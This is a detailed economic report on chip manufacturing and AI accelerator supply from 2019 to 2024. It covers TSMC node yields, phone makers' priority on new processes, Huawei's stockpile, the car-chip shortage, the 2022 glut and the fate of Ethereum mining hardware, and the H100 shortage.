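When defect density falls from 0.5 to 0.1, a wafer yields about 50% more working phone chips but nearly 25 times as many working accelerators. At a hypothetical wafer price of $16,000, the cost per working chip falls from $41 to $28 for phones and from more than $13,000 to about $550 for accelerators. A phone maker can therefore start using a new process while defects still make accelerators too expensive to produce on it.

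The formula is a simplification and is least reliable for big chips on a new node. TSMC published early results for N5 in December 2019, a few months before volume production. Its small test chip, at 0.18 cm², had an average yield of about 80 per cent. Cutress (2019), in *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020*, used this to calculate a density of 1.27 defects per cm² and a yield of 32 per cent for a 1 cm² phone chip. The simple formula gives 28 per cent. His 32 per cent fits Murphy's model, a common alternative in which some areas have more defects than others, so more chips escape damage. For an 8 cm² chip, the simple formula gives one good chip in 26,000 and Murphy's model about one in 100, both too few for a product.

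Designers of large chips can also sell some of the faulty ones. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 5nm Process to Power Zen 4* notes that a processor with a defect may still sell with fewer cores enabled. Nvidia's A100 uses 108 of the 128 processing blocks on its chip, which leaves 20 to spare. Suppose such blocks cover 60 per cent of an 8 cm² chip and there are always enough spares. Only the other 3.2 cm² then has to be free of defects, so the yield rises from 2 to 20 per cent at 0.5 defects per cm², and from 45 to 73 per cent at 0.1. The phone chip still has a higher yield at both densities.

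Phone makers also have financial reasons to adopt new processes first. Cutress points out that high-performance mobile processors can absorb the high cost of moving to a new process. A hypothetical design cost of $500 million would add $2.50 to each of 200 million phones but $1,000 to each of 500,000 accelerators. Because phones run on batteries, they also benefit from lower power use, and TSMC advertised N5 as using 30 per cent less power than N7 at the same speed.

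### What accelerators gained from phones

Apple was the most important of these early customers. Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Apple-TSMC*, estimate that Apple has taken more than half of each new TSMC node at launch since the 20-nanometre generation of 2014. TSMC knew Apple's orders up to three years ahead, which made it less risky to build a factory before other customers needed it. They conclude that Apple effectively paid for TSMC to learn how to make each node work. The shares come from a model, since TSMC does not publish sales by customer and node, but the conclusion is plausible given the scale of TSMC's capital spending, which they put at $98 billion from 2019 to 2022, more than in the previous 14 years combined.

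Large orders also reduced defects, because every wafer gives engineers more evidence of what goes wrong. N7 entered volume production in April 2018, and TSMC had made a billion working chips on it by 2020, according to HotHardware's *Achievement Unlocked*. TSMC credited this volume with improving quality. Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, reports that N7 reached 0.09 defects per cm² within three quarters of volume production, and that N5 was at 0.10 to 0.11 in August 2020. At 0.09, the simple formula gives a yield of 48 per cent for the A100's chip, before Nvidia switches off any defective parts.

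The table shows the node of each company's leading phone processor in each year's phones. N6 is a refinement of N7, and N4 of N5.

| Year | Apple | Qualcomm | MediaTek | Huawei | Nvidia's newest accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | N7 | N7 | 12 nm | N7 | V100, 12 nm |
| 2020 | N5 | N7 | N7 | N5 | A100, N7 |
| 2021 | N5 | Samsung 5 nm | N6 | No new chip | A100, N7 |
| 2022 | N4 | Samsung 4 nm, then N4 | N4 | No new chip | H100, N5 family |

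Nvidia introduced the A100 about two years after N7 entered volume production, and the H100 about two years after N5 did. Defects explain only the first part of each delay. By August 2020, N5 could already make an 8 cm² chip with a yield of about 45 per cent. Nvidia had launched the A100 only three months earlier, so its design schedule probably accounts for much of the remaining wait. Another likely reason is that phone makers had already booked most of the capacity.

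Phone makers were sometimes still using a production process when accelerator makers began to use it. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, expected Apple to adopt 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2022, but Apple's first 3-nanometre phone came out in 2023. Its 2022 phones therefore still used the N5 family at the same time as the H100.

### Who held the advanced lines in 2020 and 2021

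TSMC's new N5 process grew to a fifth of its wafer revenue within a year. According to TSMC's *Q4 2020 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021), phones brought in 51 per cent of the company's revenue in the last quarter of 2020, when its factories ran at an "extremely high level" of utilisation. TSMC's largest customer accounted for 25 per cent of revenue in 2020. TSMC does not name the customer, but analysts cited by the Taipei Times (2021) take it to be Apple. Its share rose to 26 per cent in 2021 (Taipei Times, 2022).

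Counterpoint Research's *Foundry Industry’s Robust Revenue Growth to Continue in 2021* (2021) forecast that phones would use more than 80 per cent of the year's 5-nanometre wafers. Apple would take 53 per cent and Qualcomm 24, according to PhoneArena's *Apple to take 53% of TSMC's 5nm chip production this year*. PhoneArena treats these as shares of TSMC's output, but the forecast seems to include Samsung's 5-nanometre wafers too. If so, Apple's share of TSMC's 5-nanometre output would have been higher than 53 per cent, because Apple bought only from TSMC.

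Demand for 7-nanometre wafers came from a wider mix of buyers. Counterpoint expected phones to take 35 per cent of them in 2021, AMD 27 per cent and Nvidia 21 per cent. AMD needed wafers for PC and server processors, for graphics cards and for the chips in two new game consoles, the PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series X, which went on sale in November 2020. Most of Nvidia's share probably went to data-centre chips, because Samsung made its new gaming processors, which were not included in this count. Moving a tenth of the phone makers' 7-nanometre wafers to Nvidia would have increased Nvidia's supply by about a sixth.

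It is less clear whether Nvidia wanted those extra wafers. Counterpoint expected the 7-nanometre lines to be 95 to 100 per cent full all year, and thought newcomers would struggle to get any capacity. But in January 2021 TSMC's C.C. Wei told analysts that most of the wafer shortage was on older nodes, not at 7 or 5 nanometres. Both can be true if the large customers had reserved what they needed, leaving little for anyone whose plans changed.

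Advanced capacity soon tightened. On TSMC's *Q2 2021 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021) in July, Wei said he expected capacity to stay tight into 2022 because demand was strong for both advanced and specialised processes. The pandemic had increased sales of computers and cloud services. TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, which covers PC, console and server chips as well as accelerators, had grown by 39 per cent in 2020, compared with 23 per cent for phones.

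Qualcomm's supply problems in 2021 show the advantage of having chips made at TSMC. PhoneArena's *Apple to receive the majority of 5nm wafer shipments this year* reports that TSMC made Qualcomm's main phone processor for 2020 and Samsung made the one for 2021. Counterpoint Research (2021) reported in May that Samsung's 5-nanometre yields were relatively low and that Qualcomm was also short of radio and power-management chips. Qualcomm's rival MediaTek had its affordable 5G chips made at TSMC and did not face these constraints. Counterpoint expected MediaTek to supply 37 per cent of phone processors that year and Qualcomm 31 per cent. Qualcomm responded by ordering more 6- and 5-nanometre wafers from TSMC, which put still more phone chips on the node family used for the A100.

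### Huawei's stockpile

Huawei was one of the world's largest phone makers in 2020 and designed its own Kirin processors. On 15 May that year, the US government announced that foreign chipmakers using American technology would need a licence to supply Huawei. Frumusanu (2020) reported in *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September* that TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders that day. According to Fortune (2020), earlier orders could still ship for 120 days, so Huawei had until mid-September to collect as many chips as TSMC could finish.

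Huawei had begun stocking up earlier. TSMC began expanding production of 7-nanometre 5G base station chips for Huawei in late 2019 and delivered more than 2 million before the deadline, according to *TSMC reportedly helped Huawei stockpile 2 million 5G base station chips* (2020), CnTechPost's summary of a Bloomberg story. The order was so large that TSMC executives wondered whether they had underestimated world demand for 5G.

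Phone chips were harder to collect in time, because N5 had only just entered production. PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei in a bind* reports that TSMC delivered 8.8 million of the 15 million 5-nanometre Kirin chips that Huawei had ordered. An expert cited by Counterpoint Research estimated the stock at about 10 million, enough for roughly half a year. Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, had already announced in August that Huawei would stop developing its flagship phone chips (Barrett, 2020, *The U.S. wanted to starve Huawei of chips. It's working*).

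TSMC's annual report gives an idea of the rush. Its second-largest customer, which analysts take to be Huawei, paid it NT$152.9 billion in 2019 and NT$167.4 billion in 2020. If all of the 2020 sales fell in the eight and a half months before the deadline, they averaged NT$19.7 billion a month, 55 per cent more than the monthly average in 2019. Part of the increase came from the higher price of 5-nanometre wafers.

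The stock of phone chips was small by TSMC's standards, though. At about 580 good chips per wafer, 8.8 million Kirins would take about 15,000 wafers. TSMC planned to process 20,000 wafers a month at the 5-nanometre factory it was then building in Arizona.

Other buyers immediately took up the TSMC capacity that Huawei's removal freed. The amount could have been large, since TSMC's second-largest customer accounted for 12 per cent of its 2020 revenue, but TSMC's revenue still rose by 4.4 per cent in dollars in the first full quarter without Huawei. Caixin's *U.S.-China Tensions Worsen Chip Crunch, TSMC Chairman Says* (2021) reports that Mark Liu, the chairman, said other companies had rushed to fill the gap Huawei left in the market. Much of the capacity therefore seems to have passed from one phone maker to others.

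### The shortage of older chips

Car makers faced a different shortage, because many of the chips in a car, such as the microcontrollers that run its basic functions, are made with processes that were new in the 2000s. In January 2021, Wei named 130, 55 and 40 nanometres as the nodes where supply was tightest. No foundry could make an A100 on those lines, and the newest lithography machines would not have helped a company that needed microcontrollers.

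The shortage began with a badly timed cut in orders. TSMC said that car companies' suppliers kept reducing their orders through the third quarter of 2020, then wanted chips again in the fourth. By then other customers had taken the capacity. Car chips had brought in only about 3 per cent of TSMC's revenue, and a chip takes at least six months to reach a car factory through several tiers of suppliers. Car makers built nearly 8 million fewer cars in 2021 than expected, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

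TSMC responded by reallocating capacity. It persuaded other customers to give up wafers and planned to make nearly 60 per cent more microcontrollers in 2021 than in 2020. New capacity came more slowly. Counterpoint found that smaller foundries preferred raising prices to building new factories, and TSMC's own 28-nanometre expansion in Nanjing would not reach full output until mid-2023.

The two shortages were partly connected. An advanced processor is useless without the cheap chips that control its power supply, and a lack of those chips was one of the things that held Qualcomm back. Servers and graphics cards need similar parts.

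### How orders came to exaggerate demand

Buyers who feared a shortage ordered more than they were using. Liu said in March 2021 that uncertainty over relations between the United States and China had led some companies to double their orders. The simplest way to do this is to order the same part from two suppliers, take whichever arrives first and cancel the other order. Both suppliers then count the same demand.

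Double-booking works best for standard parts. Counterpoint expected it on the older nodes, and more of it at the smaller foundries than at TSMC. A designer cannot place a second order for an N7 chip with Samsung, because the design fits only TSMC's process, but the designer can still ask TSMC for more chips than it needs.

Orders can also mislead a foundry when nobody is bluffing. In a hypothetical example, a phone maker and its chip designer each hold one month's stock. Phone sales rise by 10 per cent, and both companies raise their stock to two months' worth over six months to be safer.

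| Units per month | Before | While stocks rise | First month after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones sold | 100 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Chips the phone maker orders | 100 | 130 | 110 | 110 |
| Chips the designer orders from the foundry | 100 | 157 | 70 | 110 |

The phone maker wants 220 chips in stock instead of 100, so it buys an extra 20 a month. The designer now sells 130 chips a month and wants 260 in stock, so it orders about 27 more a month than it sells. Orders to the foundry are up 57 per cent, although people are buying only 10 per cent more phones. When the phone maker has enough stock, its orders fall to 110. The designer then needs only 220 chips in stock, so it uses up the other 40 and orders 70, although phone sales have not changed. If the designer had expected to receive only two-thirds of what it asked for, it would have ordered 235 a month during the build-up.

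Companies further from the final customer see larger swings in orders, which economists call the bullwhip effect. The foundry is far from that customer and needs years to build a factory.

There is good evidence that chip designers built up stocks, at least early on. Counterpoint found that major designers held about 79 days of stock in the third quarter of 2020, up from an average of 70 since 2016. TSMC told analysts in January 2021 that its customers would hold more stock than usual for longer, and Wei did not expect them to return to their earlier levels even if vaccines ended the pandemic.

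Liu told *TIME* magazine that people were "definitely accumulating chips" somewhere in the supply chain, Taiwan News reported. A US Commerce Department survey seems to contradict this. The department asked chipmakers and their customers about the shortage in September 2021 and received more than 150 responses. It found no sign of hoarding, and the median stock among chip buyers had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Inventory Drops to 5 Days*.

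These accounts mostly describe different companies. A car maker could be days from running out of chips while a chip designer or distributor further up the supply chain held months of stock, and a median would not reveal a few large hoards. Double ordering also need not produce any stock during a shortage, since suppliers fill only part of each order. The survey is therefore weak evidence against double ordering, but it does show that real demand had grown. The U.S. Department of Commerce found that the median demand reported by buyers was as much as 17 per cent higher in 2021 than in 2019.

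Advance payment gave foundries a way to tell real orders from precautionary ones, because a customer that has to put down money on every wafer has less reason to order twice what it needs. In January 2021 Wei said that TSMC did not commonly use contracts that guaranteed future orders. By July he spoke of "different ways to secure their commitment", and an analyst on the call said that many of TSMC's customers had signed long-term contracts with other foundries. By October more of TSMC's customers were paying in advance, where only "one or two" had done so before, according to BusinessLIVE's *TSMC lifts 2021 revenue growth target to 24% amid robust chip demand* (2021). Prepayment favours buyers with cash and moves some of the risk of a slump from the foundry to its customers.

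TSMC raised its capital spending from $17.2 billion in 2020 to $30 billion in 2021, and planned to spend $40 billion to $44 billion in 2022, as SDxCentral (2022) reported. Between 70 and 80 per cent of the 2022 budget was for advanced processes. Wei said that TSMC based its plans on long-term demand for 5G and high-performance computing. He accepted that customers might at some point cut their orders to run down stocks, but expected any correction to be milder than earlier ones.

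High-performance computing overtook phones as TSMC's largest source of revenue in the first quarter of 2022, according to Counterpoint Research's *Foundry Revenue Share by Vendors*. That category includes Apple's Mac processors and AMD's PC chips, so accelerators had not yet displaced phones from the newest lines. They began to do so later in the decade.

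## The glut of 2022 and what became of the mining hardware

Demand for chips fell in several markets in 2022. People who had bought a computer during lockdown didn't need another, and inflation left households with less to spend. PC shipments fell by about 16 per cent that year and smartphone shipments by about 11 per cent. Ether had lost about 70 per cent of its value by June, and in September Ethereum abolished mining. Companies that had based their orders on a shortage now had too much stock.

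### Nvidia's unsold chips

Nvidia's gaming revenue fell by 44 per cent in a single quarter, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results*. In May, according to a statement on TechPowerUp, the company had forecast total revenue of $8.10 billion for that quarter, but it took in $6.70 billion.

| Quarter ending | Gaming | Workstation graphics | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
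| 30 January 2022 | $3.42 billion | $0.64 billion | $3.26 billion |
| 1 May 2022 | $3.62 billion | $0.62 billion | $3.75 billion |
| 31 July 2022 | $2.04 billion | $0.50 billion | $3.81 billion |
| 30 October 2022 | $1.57 billion | $0.20 billion | $3.83 billion |
| 29 January 2023 | $1.83 billion | $0.23 billion | $3.62 billion |

Nvidia blamed the economy and said it could not work out how much of the fall came from miners. Sales of workstation cards, which mostly go to designers and engineers, fell by two-thirds between May and October, so mining was not the only cause. But some miners bought workstation cards too, so these figures only partly support Nvidia's explanation.

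Nvidia's revenue also fell further than sales to gamers did, because the company sold fewer cards to its distributors so that they could clear their stock, which is the bullwhip effect in reverse.

Nvidia had to write off part of its supply. Its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2023 Results* reports inventory charges of $2.17 billion for the year, with $1.04 billion for products Nvidia already held and $1.13 billion for products it had promised to buy and no longer expected to sell. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, attributed the first of these charges to long-term commitments Nvidia had made when components were scarce.

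The charges covered data-centre chips of the A100's generation as well as gaming cards, mainly because Nvidia had expected more demand from China. So for a few months in 2022, the leading maker of AI accelerators thought it had too many of some models. Converge Digest reported that Nvidia shipped the first H100s in the same quarter that its gaming revenue hit its low.

Resale prices of graphics cards fell by about 60 per cent in a year. That drop would take an RTX 3080 from its summer 2021 average of $1,661 to about $660, just under its list price. Kiffer and colleagues show that resale values were already falling before Ethereum's long-planned switch to proof of stake. TechPowerUp reported that miners flooded the market with used cards after the switch.

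### Where Ethereum's mining power went

On 15 September 2022 Ethereum moved to proof of stake, a change known as the Merge, which immediately ended miners' income from the network. Ethereum now picks who adds the next block from among people who have locked up ether as a deposit, so guessing faster no longer gives anyone an advantage.

Kiffer and her colleagues at ETH Zurich measured how much of the mining power moved to other coins. Guesses per second are not comparable between coins because each coin's puzzle takes a different amount of work. So they took 12 Nvidia and AMD cards that mining sites recommended for Ethereum, looked up each card's speed on the other puzzles, and divided it by the card's speed on Ethereum's. For a coin called Ergo, the ratio ranged from 1.72 to 2.45, with a median of 1.94.

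Ergo's network sped up from 26.13 to 149.39 trillion guesses a second between 7 and 15 September, a rise of 123.26 trillion. Dividing that rise by the median ratio of a card's Ergo speed to its Ethereum speed gives the equivalent of 63.5 trillion Ethereum guesses a second. Dividing by the highest ratio gives 50.3 trillion, a conservative estimate that would be right if every new miner used the card best suited to Ergo. The table uses the conservative estimate for each coin. Ethereum's network made 874 trillion guesses a second on 7 September.

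| Coin | Mining power gained, in trillions of Ethereum guesses a second | Share of Ethereum's |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum Classic | 226.6 | 25.9% |
| Ergo | 50.3 | 5.8% |
| EthereumPoW | 46.2 | 5.3% |
| Ravencoin | 21.7 | 2.5% |
| Ethereum Fair | 5.9 | 0.7% |
| Smaller coins | 7.4 | 0.8% |
| Total | 358.1 | 41.0% |

At least 41 per cent of Ethereum's mining power therefore moved to other coins at the peak, or 48 per cent using the median ratios, but the peak lasted only a few days. These coins included EthereumPoW and Ethereum Fair, new offshoots of Ethereum that still relied on mining. On 1 March 2023, more than five months later, at least 12 per cent of Ethereum's former power was still being used to mine the five main coins.

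These are minimums because the researchers counted only coins with a visible jump in speed. Some miners had quit before September, so the share that moved is lower, about a third, when measured against Ethereum's all-time peak of about 1,070 trillion. The totals also include some ASICs, which could mine only Ethereum Classic and the offshoots.

The newcomers earned very little. Kiffer and colleagues divided the dollar value of the coins and fees each network paid out by the network's computing power, and found that income per unit of computing power fell by 87.7 per cent. The smaller coins paid out far less than Ethereum had, and more miners now shared the payout.

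This was income before electricity costs, so profits fell even further. A card that had earned $2 a day would now earn about 25 cents. At that income, an RTX 3080 using 5.9 kilowatt-hours a day would lose money wherever power cost more than about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the price in Inner Mongolia.

At first, a handful of miners did almost all the mining on Ethereum Fair for two hours and on EthereumPoW for 25 hours, while the puzzles were still very easy. Large miners rushed to Ergo, however, where the puzzle became much harder and mining paid badly for long periods until the developers changed the rules.

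Some people kept mining at a loss because they expected prices to rise or believed in the coins. One miner wrote on a forum that his cards heated his workshop more cheaply than propane. Other miners rented out their cards through online marketplaces.

### What a mining card can do for AI

Most of the cards that Ethereum miners owned were ordinary gaming cards, which can run AI programs. The size of their memory and the speed of their links to other chips limit how useful they are. The special mining cards are further limited because Nvidia had slowed down some of their functions.

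An AI model runs fast only if its parameters, the numbers it has learned, fit in the card's memory. At the usual two bytes each, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 gigabytes and one with 70 billion needs 140. The table used to mine Ethereum took up about 4 gigabytes, so miners had no reason to pay for much more memory. The RTX 3060 Ti and 3070 have 8 gigabytes and the original 3080 has 10. The RTX 3090 has 24, which is one reason academic researchers liked it. Storing each parameter in fewer bits lets a larger model fit, usually with some loss of quality.

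Splitting a large model across several cards gets around the memory limit, but the cards then have to exchange data constantly. Mining cards never needed to do this, because each one guesses alone and reports only a short result. The CMP 170HX, Nvidia's most powerful mining card, connects to the rest of the computer at about 1 gigabyte a second, while a pair of A100s can exchange data at up to 600 gigabytes a second. Moving 2 gigabytes, the size of a model with a billion parameters, takes about two seconds over the mining card's link and less than a hundredth of a second between A100s.

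Xing tested the CMP 170HX for AI in 2025. The card makes a good test case because it shares the A100's chip design. His paper says Ethereum switched to proof of stake in 2023 rather than 2022, but the error doesn't affect his measurements.

The chip's theoretical speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is 12.63 trillion operations a second, but Xing measured 0.39 trillion, about one thirty-second of that. Nvidia had slowed the fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. AI programs consist largely of such calculations. When Xing rebuilt the test software to multiply and add in separate steps, the speed rose to about 6.2 trillion, half the theoretical figure.

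Many AI programs use 16-bit numbers instead. Two benchmark programs came close to the card's theoretical 50 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but PyTorch, the software most AI researchers use, reached only about 6.3 trillion. Xing found no practical way to fix this, because a fix would require rewriting large parts of PyTorch.

He then ran a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, chosen to fit in 8 gigabytes. For comparison, he scaled down an A100's results to match the mining card's fewer processing blocks and slightly slower memory. Reading a prompt depends mostly on arithmetic speed, and the card reached only 14 to 45 per cent of the expected speed, even with the workaround. Writing an answer depends more on memory speed, which Nvidia had not restricted, and the card reached 39 to 78 per cent. Its energy use per word was about the same as an A100's.

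An old mining card can run a small model at a reasonable speed if its owner is willing to adapt the software, but it is of little use to a company training a large model. Even if every CMP 170HX that Nvidia sold went to AI, the cards would add little to the world's supply of accelerators. Used gaming cards were more helpful because there were millions of them and they ran standard software, but they mostly suited hobbyists, students and small laboratories.

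### Mining companies that tried renting out GPUs

The Canadian miner HIVE had one of the largest fleets. A week before the Merge, it was already testing some of its Nvidia A40s, data-centre cards with 48 gigabytes of memory, for cloud computing (Cryptonewz, 2022). Hut 8, another Canadian miner, said its newest GPUs could switch to AI or film effects on demand. After the Merge, HIVE set out to turn its 38,000 Nvidia GPUs into a cloud service (Sharp, *HIVE's Evolution Continues with GPU Cloud Venture*).

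HIVE's chief executive hoped in July 2023 that GPU computing would eventually bring in $100 million a year, according to Blockworks' *Crypto miner Hive CEO anticipates $100M annual revenue from GPU computing*. The business's annual revenue was then running at just over $1 million. The target equals about $2,600 per card a year, or 30 cents for every hour of the year. By March 2024, annual revenue was running at $7.2 million, according to Finance Magnates' *Crypto Miner HIVE Sees 8% Revenue Growth, Expands into AI Computing*.

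New chips earned much more. HIVE (2026) reported that a single cluster of Nvidia B200s added about $15 million a year to contracts worth about $20 million in 2026. By then the company's cloud had about 5,500 GPUs, far fewer than its old mining fleet. HIVE still got 93 per cent of its revenue from mining in the year to March 2026, though it now mined Bitcoin.

CoreWeave is the best-known success, and it did not depend on old mining cards either. Three commodities traders in New Jersey founded it in 2017 (Fortune, 2024) as Atlantic Crypto (Fortune, 2025). It was already renting out GPUs for AI before the Merge, but Ethereum mining brought in $9.7 million of its $15.8 million revenue in 2022 (The Block, *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum*, 2025).

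CoreWeave's revenue then rose to $229 million in 2023 and $1.9 billion in 2024. A mining fleet that earned $9.7 million could not have produced that much revenue, and the company bought new accelerators, largely with borrowed money. Mining left it with experience in running large numbers of GPUs and an early start in renting them out.

### Why AI companies wanted the mining sites

Bitcoin miners' ASICs can only solve Bitcoin's puzzle, so they are useless for AI. But a large mine needs a great deal of electricity, and miners had spent years securing land and the grid connections that new data centres now struggled to get.

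AI companies and their suppliers have signed very large leases for these sites. The table shows the average yearly rent per megawatt for each contract, calculated by dividing its total value by its length and capacity.

| Site owner | Tenant | Capacity | Term | Contract | Yearly rent per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific, six sites | CoreWeave | 590 MW | 12 years | $10.2 billion | $1.4 million |
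| Hut 8, Louisiana | Fluidstack | 245 MW | 15 years | $7.0 billion | $1.9 million |
| Hut 8, Texas | Unnamed | 352 MW | 15 years | $9.8 billion | $1.9 million |
| CleanSpark, Georgia | Unnamed | 175 MW | 20 years | $6.6 billion | $1.9 million |
| Riot, Texas | An AI lab | 191 MW | 20 years | $9.1 billion | $2.4 million |
| Hut 8, December 2026 | An AI lab | about 200 MW from the grid | 18 years | $7.2 billion | $2.0 million |

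The Core Scientific figures come from The Block. CNA's *Hut 8 signs $9.8 billion AI data center lease* covers the Texas lease of July 2026, the second of that size with the same tenant. Crypto Valley Journal's *CleanSpark secures USD 6.6 billion AI data center lease* describes the Georgia contract. Money Morning's *A Bitcoin Miner Just Locked a $9.1 Billion AI Lease* (2026) gives Riot's own figures and notes that Bloomberg named the tenant as Anthropic. The yearly rents are only roughly comparable because rents often rise over time, which gives longer leases a higher average.

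The tenants bring their own accelerators, so the rent pays for a building and its power. In most cases the owner must first put up a new building. A miner can switch off its machines when power is expensive, but an AI data centre needs steady power, backup and much better cooling. CleanSpark expects to spend $10 million to $12 million per megawatt, or about $2 billion in Georgia. At $1.9 million a year per megawatt, the rent would cover that spending in five to six and a half years, before interest.

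Construction also takes time. CleanSpark's tenant will start getting its capacity in late 2027, and Riot plans to deliver all of its capacity by June 2028. These sites give companies somewhere to run accelerators, but they do not increase the supply of accelerators.

Hut 8's latest contract gives the clearest comparison between the value of a site and the value of its mining machines. The Block's *Hut 8 signs 18-year, $7.2 billion data center lease* (2026) puts the company's AI leases at $35.4 billion in total. The day it announced the new lease, Hut 8 disclosed that it might pay American Bitcoin, a miner it controls, up to $460.7 million to end mining arrangements at four sites. American Bitcoin has 45 days to move its machines off about 200 megawatts of capacity, according to Coin Insider's *Hut 8 Signs $7.2 Billion AI Data Center Lease*. The payment is not a true market price because Hut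 8 owns most of American Bitcoin, but Hut 8 would be unlikely to offer so much to remove the machines if they earned more than an AI tenant would pay.

In 2022, Hashrate Index valued all the GPUs then mining Ethereum at $7.19 billion, almost exactly the value of Hut 8's December lease. The comparison overstates the lease's value because the tenant pays over 18 years. Hut 8 expects an average income of $400 million a year from it. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, that income is worth about $3.3 billion today, before construction costs, which is still a very large sum for the use of one connection of about 200 megawatts.

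### What manufacturers learned from the glut

Memory makers suffered more than Nvidia. Phones and PCs used roughly half of the world's DRAM, and when their sales fell, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were left with large stocks and collapsing prices. In October 2022 SK Hynix said it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half. Micron said the next month that it would start about 20 per cent fewer wafers, and later deepened the cut to nearly 30 per cent. Samsung resisted cutting production until April 2023, when it announced a cut and a 96 per cent fall in quarterly profit.

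Starting fewer wafers lowers output while the cut lasts, and a chipmaker can reverse the cut within months. Cutting investment lowers output later and for longer. A memory maker that decided in early 2023 not to build a cleanroom lost little output before 2025 or 2026. TSMC also cut investment, spending about $36 billion in 2022, several billion less than it had planned.

These cuts probably limited ordinary DRAM more than HBM, which was then a small part of the market and in which SK Hynix said it would keep investing. But the two share factory space, so building fewer cleanrooms left less capacity to expand either when demand returned. This caution was not the main cause of the later shortages, because even a confident memory maker in 2022 would have planned for more phones and PCs, not for the AI boom that followed ChatGPT's release that November.

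Nvidia's response was quicker, as its supply commitments show. These are binding orders for components and factory capacity that it has yet to receive.

| Date | Supply commitments | Inventory |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | $4.79 billion | $2.11 billion |
| May 2022 | $9.59 billion | $3.16 billion |
| July 2022 | $9.22 billion | $3.89 billion |
| January 2023 | $4.92 billion | $5.16 billion |
| April 2023 | $7.27 billion | $4.61 billion |
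| July 2023 | $11.15 billion | $4.32 billion |

Between July 2022 and January 2023, Nvidia's purchase commitments fell by nearly half while its unsold stock grew. It therefore entered the AI boom with far fewer parts on order than six months earlier. The totals combine gaming and data-centre products, so it is unclear whether Nvidia ordered fewer AI accelerators.

Nvidia's *Q1FY24 CFO Commentary* shows commitments rising again by April 2023, and in May the company said it was significantly increasing supply of the H100 and its other data-centre products (Nvidia (2023)). By July the commitments had passed their 2022 level, and Nvidia attributed the increase largely to the long-term needs of its data-centre business.

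## Cloud demand and the H100 shortage, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after Nvidia began shipping the H100, its fastest accelerator at the time. The chatbot's success persuaded large technology companies and many startups to build or run their own AI models. By the summer of 2023, customers who wanted thousands of H100s could rarely get them quickly from the big cloud companies, and Nvidia was choosing who would receive the next ones.

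### Why gaming cards could not replace the H100

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which learns by predicting the next piece of text and adjusting its parameters when it is wrong. Developers split each batch of text among many GPUs so that training takes months rather than decades. Each GPU calculates how the parameters should change, and the GPUs combine their results before starting the next batch, so they sit idle if that exchange is slow.

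The best contemporary account of the shortage is Pascal's (2023) survey *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, which draws on anonymous cloud executives and engineers. Most buyers wanted servers with eight H100s and network links that carried 3,200 gigabits (400 gigabytes) a second. Falcon-40B, a model with 40 billion parameters, was trained on 384 A100s. At two bytes per parameter, one full set of parameter updates takes up 80 gigabytes. A server could send that in 0.2 seconds over the fast links but would need 64 seconds over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection. The computation for one batch took roughly ten seconds, so a cluster on the slow network would have spent most of its time waiting, even with training software that hides part of the delay.

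The largest models needed far more chips. Pascal cites an estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 A100s for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The startup Inflection used 3,500 H100s for a model similar to the older GPT-3.5 and expected to have 22,000 running by December.

A popular model also needs GPUs to answer users for as long as the service runs. One copy of a model with 70 billion parameters barely fits on two 80-gigabyte A100s, but it would have needed six of the best gaming cards, connected by slower links.

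Many buyers insisted on the H100 even when they could have had an A100. A researcher told Pascal that the H100 did up to three times as much work for 1.5 to 2 times the cost, which at best makes each job a third to a half cheaper. Switching to AMD's accelerators was harder because most AI programs relied on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. One cloud executive estimated that the switch would take about two months of extra work, though an engineer thought that was far too high. A retired industry specialist also doubted that AMD had many chips to sell, since Nvidia had taken most of TSMC's packaging capacity.

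### What the cloud companies spent

Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than tripled in one year and more than doubled the next, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results* and Nvidia (2025). The table compares this revenue with the capital spending reported by four hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies): Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

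| Billions of dollars | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 63.6 | 52.7 | 83.0 |
| Alphabet | 31.5 | 32.3 | 52.5 |
| Meta | 32.0 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Microsoft, year to June | 23.9 | 28.1 | 44.5 |
| Four companies together | 151.0 | 141.2 | 219.2 |
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue, year to the following January | 15.0 | 47.5 | 115.2 |

The totals cover everything the companies built, including Amazon's warehouses, and Meta's figures include some lease payments. Microsoft's financial-year figures also don't show how fast its spending rose in late 2024. Microsoft reported that the book value of its property and equipment grew by $17.3 billion between June and September of that year.

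In 2023, when the shortage was worst, the four hyperscalers' total spending fell by about $10 billion while Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by $32.5 billion. Much of the first surge must therefore have come from money companies moved from other projects, such as warehouses and ordinary servers, and from buyers outside this group. The hyperscalers did not increase their total budgets until 2024, when they spent 55 per cent more. Large cloud providers accounted for more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue by the quarter ending in January 2024.

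### How long buyers waited and who got the chips

Pascal estimated that a startup ordering 5,000 H100s in the summer of 2023 could expect 2,000 to 4,000 of them after four or five months and the rest after about six. The investment bank UBS later estimated that the wait had peaked at 8 to 11 months, though the two estimates may describe different kinds of order. Microsoft's and Google's clouds had effectively run out of large blocks of H100s to rent, and Amazon's nearly had.

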